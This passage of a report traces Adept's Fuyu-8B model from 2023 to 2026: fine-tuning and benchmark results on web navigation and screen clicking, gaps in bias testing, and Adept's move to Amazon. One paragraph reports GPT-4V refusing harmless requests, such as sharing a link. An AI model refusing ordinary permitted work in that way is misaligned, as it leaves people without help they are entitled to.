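The next edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), did not include Adept. It scored 13 companies, with a mean of 41, 17 points lower than in 2024. The researchers had changed the questions and made several of them stricter, which partly explains the fall and means that Adept's 33 can't be ranked against the new scores. Only 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, scored 32 and 26.

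## What testing found and what became of the model, 2023 to 2026

Because the weights were public, outside researchers could test what Adept's card had left untested. Their results, mostly from late 2023 and 2024, support Adept's advice to fine-tune the model but also show that the released version was much worse at operating a screen than the card suggested.

### Whether fine-tuning helped

A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore followed the advice within weeks. *OtterHD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group trained Fuyu-8B further on 370,000 instruction-answer pairs from public datasets. One pass through the data took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which a university can afford. The group called the result OtterHD-8B and compared it with the untuned model.

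| Test | Fuyu-8B | OtterHD-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 10.7 | 58.3 |
| POPE (is this object in the picture?) | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| MagnifierBench, multiple choice | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| MagnifierBench, free answers | 15.2 | 39.9 |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 20.6 | 23.5 |

The fivefold gain on MMBench probably overstates how much Fuyu's understanding improved, because tuning also fixed a problem with how it answered. Li and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that Fuyu was bad at replying with an option letter or with yes or no, so it could lose points on questions it understood.

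The free-form answers on MagnifierBench are better evidence. This test has 283 questions about tiny objects, mostly in video frames of household chores, and GPT-4 judges whether the model's answer, written in its own words, is right. Fuyu didn't need to produce a letter here, and its score still more than doubled after tuning. The same group wrote the test and trained the model, so the result should be read with some caution. The gains on MM-Vet and MathVista were small. Tuning seems to have made Fuyu much better at giving usable answers and only a little better at reasoning.

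The second case is closer to what Adept had in mind. *WEBLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) contains 2,337 recordings of people using 155 real websites. The annotators worked in pairs, in which one gave instructions in a chat window, such as to open an encyclopedia and search for biotechnology, and the other carried them out in a browser. A recording has 43 turns on average, and at each turn a model has to predict the human's next action, which can be clicking on something, typing text, submitting a form, loading a web address or saying something in the chat.

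The model gets the recent conversation and actions, a shortened version of the page's code, and a list of ten likely elements. Models that accept images also get a screenshot.

A prediction of the wrong kind of action scores zero. If the kind is right and the action is a click, the score is the overlap between the element the model chose and the one the human chose:

score = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box

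Suppose the human clicked a 100-by-40-pixel button, and the model chose a 200-by-40-pixel panel that contains it. The two share 4,000 pixels and cover 8,000 in total, so the model gets 0.5. For chat messages and web addresses, the score measures how closely the text matches the human's. For typing into a field, the two scores are multiplied. The overall score is the average over all turns, times 100, so it doesn't measure how many tasks a model would complete.

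Lù and colleagues chose Fuyu partly because it could locate objects on real websites. They fine-tuned it on their training recordings and compared it with GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images and text, which they did not fine-tune.

| Recordings | Fuyu-8B, tuned | GPT-4V, not tuned | Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, tuned, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation (used to choose settings) | 31.60 | 14.26 | 35.47 |
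| Test, familiar websites | 30.92 | 12.99 | 37.43 |
| Test, new settings | 19.97 | 10.45 | 25.02 |

After tuning, Fuyu, a small public model, beat GPT-4V, a much stronger commercial one, by a wide margin, as Adept's advice suggested it might. But Lù and colleagues didn't test Fuyu without tuning, so the gap doesn't show how much tuning helped. The measure also rewards imitation. When the human navigator had answered a request with "Alright", GPT-4V wrote a longer and equally sensible reply and got little credit for it. In the new settings, GPT-4V chose the same kind of action as the human only 42 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for Fuyu, which had been tuned on thousands of examples of these annotators' work.

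A score of 31 is also less bad than it sounds. On a sample of 134 turns, Lù and colleagues asked three more people what they would do next. The original navigator's actions scored only 48.07 against their answers, because there is often more than one reasonable next step. Fuyu scored 26.24, just over half the navigator's score, and GPT-4V scored 14.95.

Fuyu compares less well with Sheared-LLaMA, which did better on all three sets even though it has less than a third as many weights and was not given the screenshot. The screenshot may not have mattered much in this task, since the page's code contains most of what a model needs. In a separate trial, GPT-4V's score fell only from 13.04 to 12.33 without the screenshot. McGill NLP's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark lists Fuyu ninth of 20 entries in the new settings. The best entry, at 28.88, is a tuned version of Llama 3 with about as many weights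 as Fuyu.

Fuyu also scored about a third lower in new settings than on familiar websites, and the other tuned models had the same problem. Adept had told users to fine-tune the model for their own use case, but a web agent tuned this way may lose a good part of the benefit when the website changes.

### Clicking on the right thing

Adept claimed in the card's introduction that Fuyu could find small items on a screen, but gave no score. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported one from its own test, ScreenSpot, which has more than 1,200 instructions for over 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. For each instruction, the model gives a click position and scores a point if that position is inside the right element. The figures below are percentages.

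| What the model had to find | Fuyu-8B | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL | CogAgent | SeeClick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text on a phone | 41.0 | 22.6 | 9.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Text on a desktop | 33.0 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Text on a website | 33.9 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Icons on a phone | 1.3 | 24.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Icons on a desktop | 3.6 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Icons on a website | 4.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
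| Average | 19.5 | 16.2 | 5.2 | 47.4 | 53.4 |

Fuyu beat GPT-4V on average, a respectable result in early 2024 for an open model of its size. It had evidently learned something about screens that Qwen-VL had not. But it found text elements only a third of the time or slightly more, and icons almost never. Adept's claim was therefore partly true for text and close to false for icons, which people use to operate much of modern software.

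Even the text score is too low for an agent. If a website task needed three clicks on text, and the errors were independent, Fuyu would get all three right about 4 per cent of the time.

The test may somewhat understate Fuyu's ability. The prompt that circulated on Hugging Face gave the model the exact word to look for, while ScreenSpot's instructions describe what the user wants, such as viewing a singer's new album. That is harder for a base model, but it is also more realistic, because people usually tell an agent what they want done rather than which button label to find.

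SeeClick is good evidence that fine-tuning helps. Cheng and colleagues made it by training Qwen-VL on about a million examples, mostly from web pages and phone screens, and the score rose from 5.2 to 53.4. Fuyu started from a higher score, so similar training might have helped it too, but they didn't try this.

*WinClick* (2025) tested models only on desktop software and added a new set of Windows screenshots. Fuyu averaged 15.3 per cent. Its other two desktop scores matched those in Cheng and colleagues' table, so it must have scored only about 9 per cent on the new set. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, averaged 21.6 per cent, so clicking was still hard for strong general models.

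By 2026 specialised models had nearly solved ScreenSpot. *DRS-GUI* (2026) reports 88.9 per cent for its own method and lists Fuyu's 19.5 per cent for comparison. In October 2026 *Seg2Click* (2026) reached 92.06 per cent with a model of nine billion weights, about the size of Fuyu. It scored 92.9 per cent on desktop icons, where Fuyu had scored 3.6. Researchers have moved on to ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test with professional software, on which the same model scores 55.22 per cent. Better training data and methods could therefore overcome Fuyu's weakness with icons without a larger model, but nobody who read the card in 2023 could have known that the weakness existed.

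### General quality

Tests of broader ability put Fuyu near the middle. In *HEMM*, Liang, Goindani and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on 30 collections of tasks, from ordinary photographs to X-rays, memes and app screens. For each task, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 (the worst model's score) to 1 (a perfect match). Fuyu averaged 0.31 and came fifth. Gemini led with 0.44, and GPT-4V scored 0.40.

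Fuyu dropped to seventh when five human annotators compared 1,000 pairs of answers, winning 42 per cent of its comparisons. The annotators ranked two instruction-tuned models, mPLUG-Owl and LLaMA-Adapter, above Fuyu, even though their automatic scores were much lower (0.21 and 0.19). That fits Adept's warning that a base model would need further training for chat. The annotators seem to have marked Fuyu down for how it answered as well as for its errors.

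Fuyu did worse on *Q-Bench+* (2024), which asks about the technical quality of pictures, for example whether a photograph is blurred or what kind of distortion it has. Fuyu answered 45.05 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 37.80 per cent. The seven-billion-weight version of LLaVA 1.5 got 58.66 per cent. On yes-or-no questions Fuyu got 53.33 per cent, barely better than chance, and the trouble with such answers that Li and colleagues found may partly explain that score.

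The missing training details also hindered research. Liang and colleagues studied whether models trained on more data did better. They left the size of Fuyu's training data blank in their table of models, but their text grouped Fuyu with models trained on more than 100 million examples, apparently based on an estimate. They also counted 9.3 billion weights, more than the model's name suggests. Li and colleagues explain the difference for Persimmon, the text model Fuyu copies. Persimmon keeps separate tables for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, and runs about as fast as a model of eight billion weights with a single table.

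### Undesirable outputs and bias

WebLINX, ScreenSpot and HEMM do little to fill the largest gap in the card, because none of them measured how often Fuyu writes something abusive, reveals private details or treats groups of people differently. HEMM includes a set of hateful memes, but the task is to recognise hatred, and a model that can recognise it may still produce it. Liang and colleagues list fairness, social biases and privacy among the things a future version of HEMM should measure.

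POPE, one of the tests in the OtterHD comparison, measures a relevant fault, which is misreporting what a picture contains. The model has to say whether a given object is in a picture, and in half the questions it isn't. Fuyu was wrong, or gave no usable answer, on about a quarter of the questions. After tuning, that share fell to 14 per cent. A figure like this would have been far more useful in the card than the line about generating faces.

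Quality tests can also favour a model that has no controls. In HEMM, GPT-4V refused some questions about hateful memes and medical images, which Liang and colleagues give as one reason for its low scores on those datasets. In WebLINX, it refused a harmless request to share a link. Many of these refusals were unhelpful and deserved to lose points, but a sensible refusal would have lost just as many. Fuyu's good results against GPT-4V are therefore no evidence that Adept was right to leave out controls.

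Lù and colleagues warned about the risks of web agents, which Adept had not done. They said an agent could misread an instruction and book the wrong flight, and that people could use such agents for spam or fraud. They wanted a human to supervise any model of this kind, and said that their own models, including the tuned Fuyu, should be used for research and not deployed.

### Fuyu-Heavy and the move to Amazon

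In January 2024, Adept presented Fuyu-Heavy, a larger model for digital agents, but did not release its weights. According to The Decoder's *Adept's multimodal Fuyu-Heavy model is adept at understanding UIs and inferring actions*, Adept called it the third most capable multimodal model, after GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra, and planned to use it in its product for businesses. Adept also compared the model's chat scores with those of Claude 2.0, so it had evidently trained Fuyu-Heavy for conversation, which it had left users to do themselves with Fuyu-8B.

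On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that Luan, several other co-founders and part of the team were joining Amazon, which would also license Adept's agent technology and models. Adept explained that building its own large models would have meant spending a great deal of effort on raising money. Much of the staff left, including Odena, who had written the main text of the Fuyu card. Adept carried on as a smaller company under Zach Brock, its former head of engineering. At Amazon, Luan led a laboratory that released Nova Act, an agent for web browsers, in March 2025.

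### Who looks after Fuyu-8B now

Nobody appears to maintain the card. It has not changed since 4 November 2023, through the release of Fuyu-Heavy, the transparency scoring and the departure of its main author. The files are still under Adept's account on Hugging Face, so Adept is nominally responsible for them. Outsiders can propose corrections, but someone with access to the files has to accept them.

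pcuenq of Hugging Face extended Adept's online demo in *Text location in screenshots* so that visitors could try the model on screenshots. In July 2025 the demo's page showed only a runtime error. Nvidia hosted Fuyu-8B under the same non-commercial licence but has since deprecated it. Lù and colleagues published their tuned Fuyu on Hugging Face, where it had four downloads in one month of spring 2025.

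Fuyu-8B's design lasted better than the model itself. Diao and colleagues took up the idea of omitting the image encoder in 2024 and improved on their first version with EVEv2 in 2025. But encoders remained common. For example, Qwen2.5-VL, which *Seg2Click* used for one of its versions in 2026, has one.
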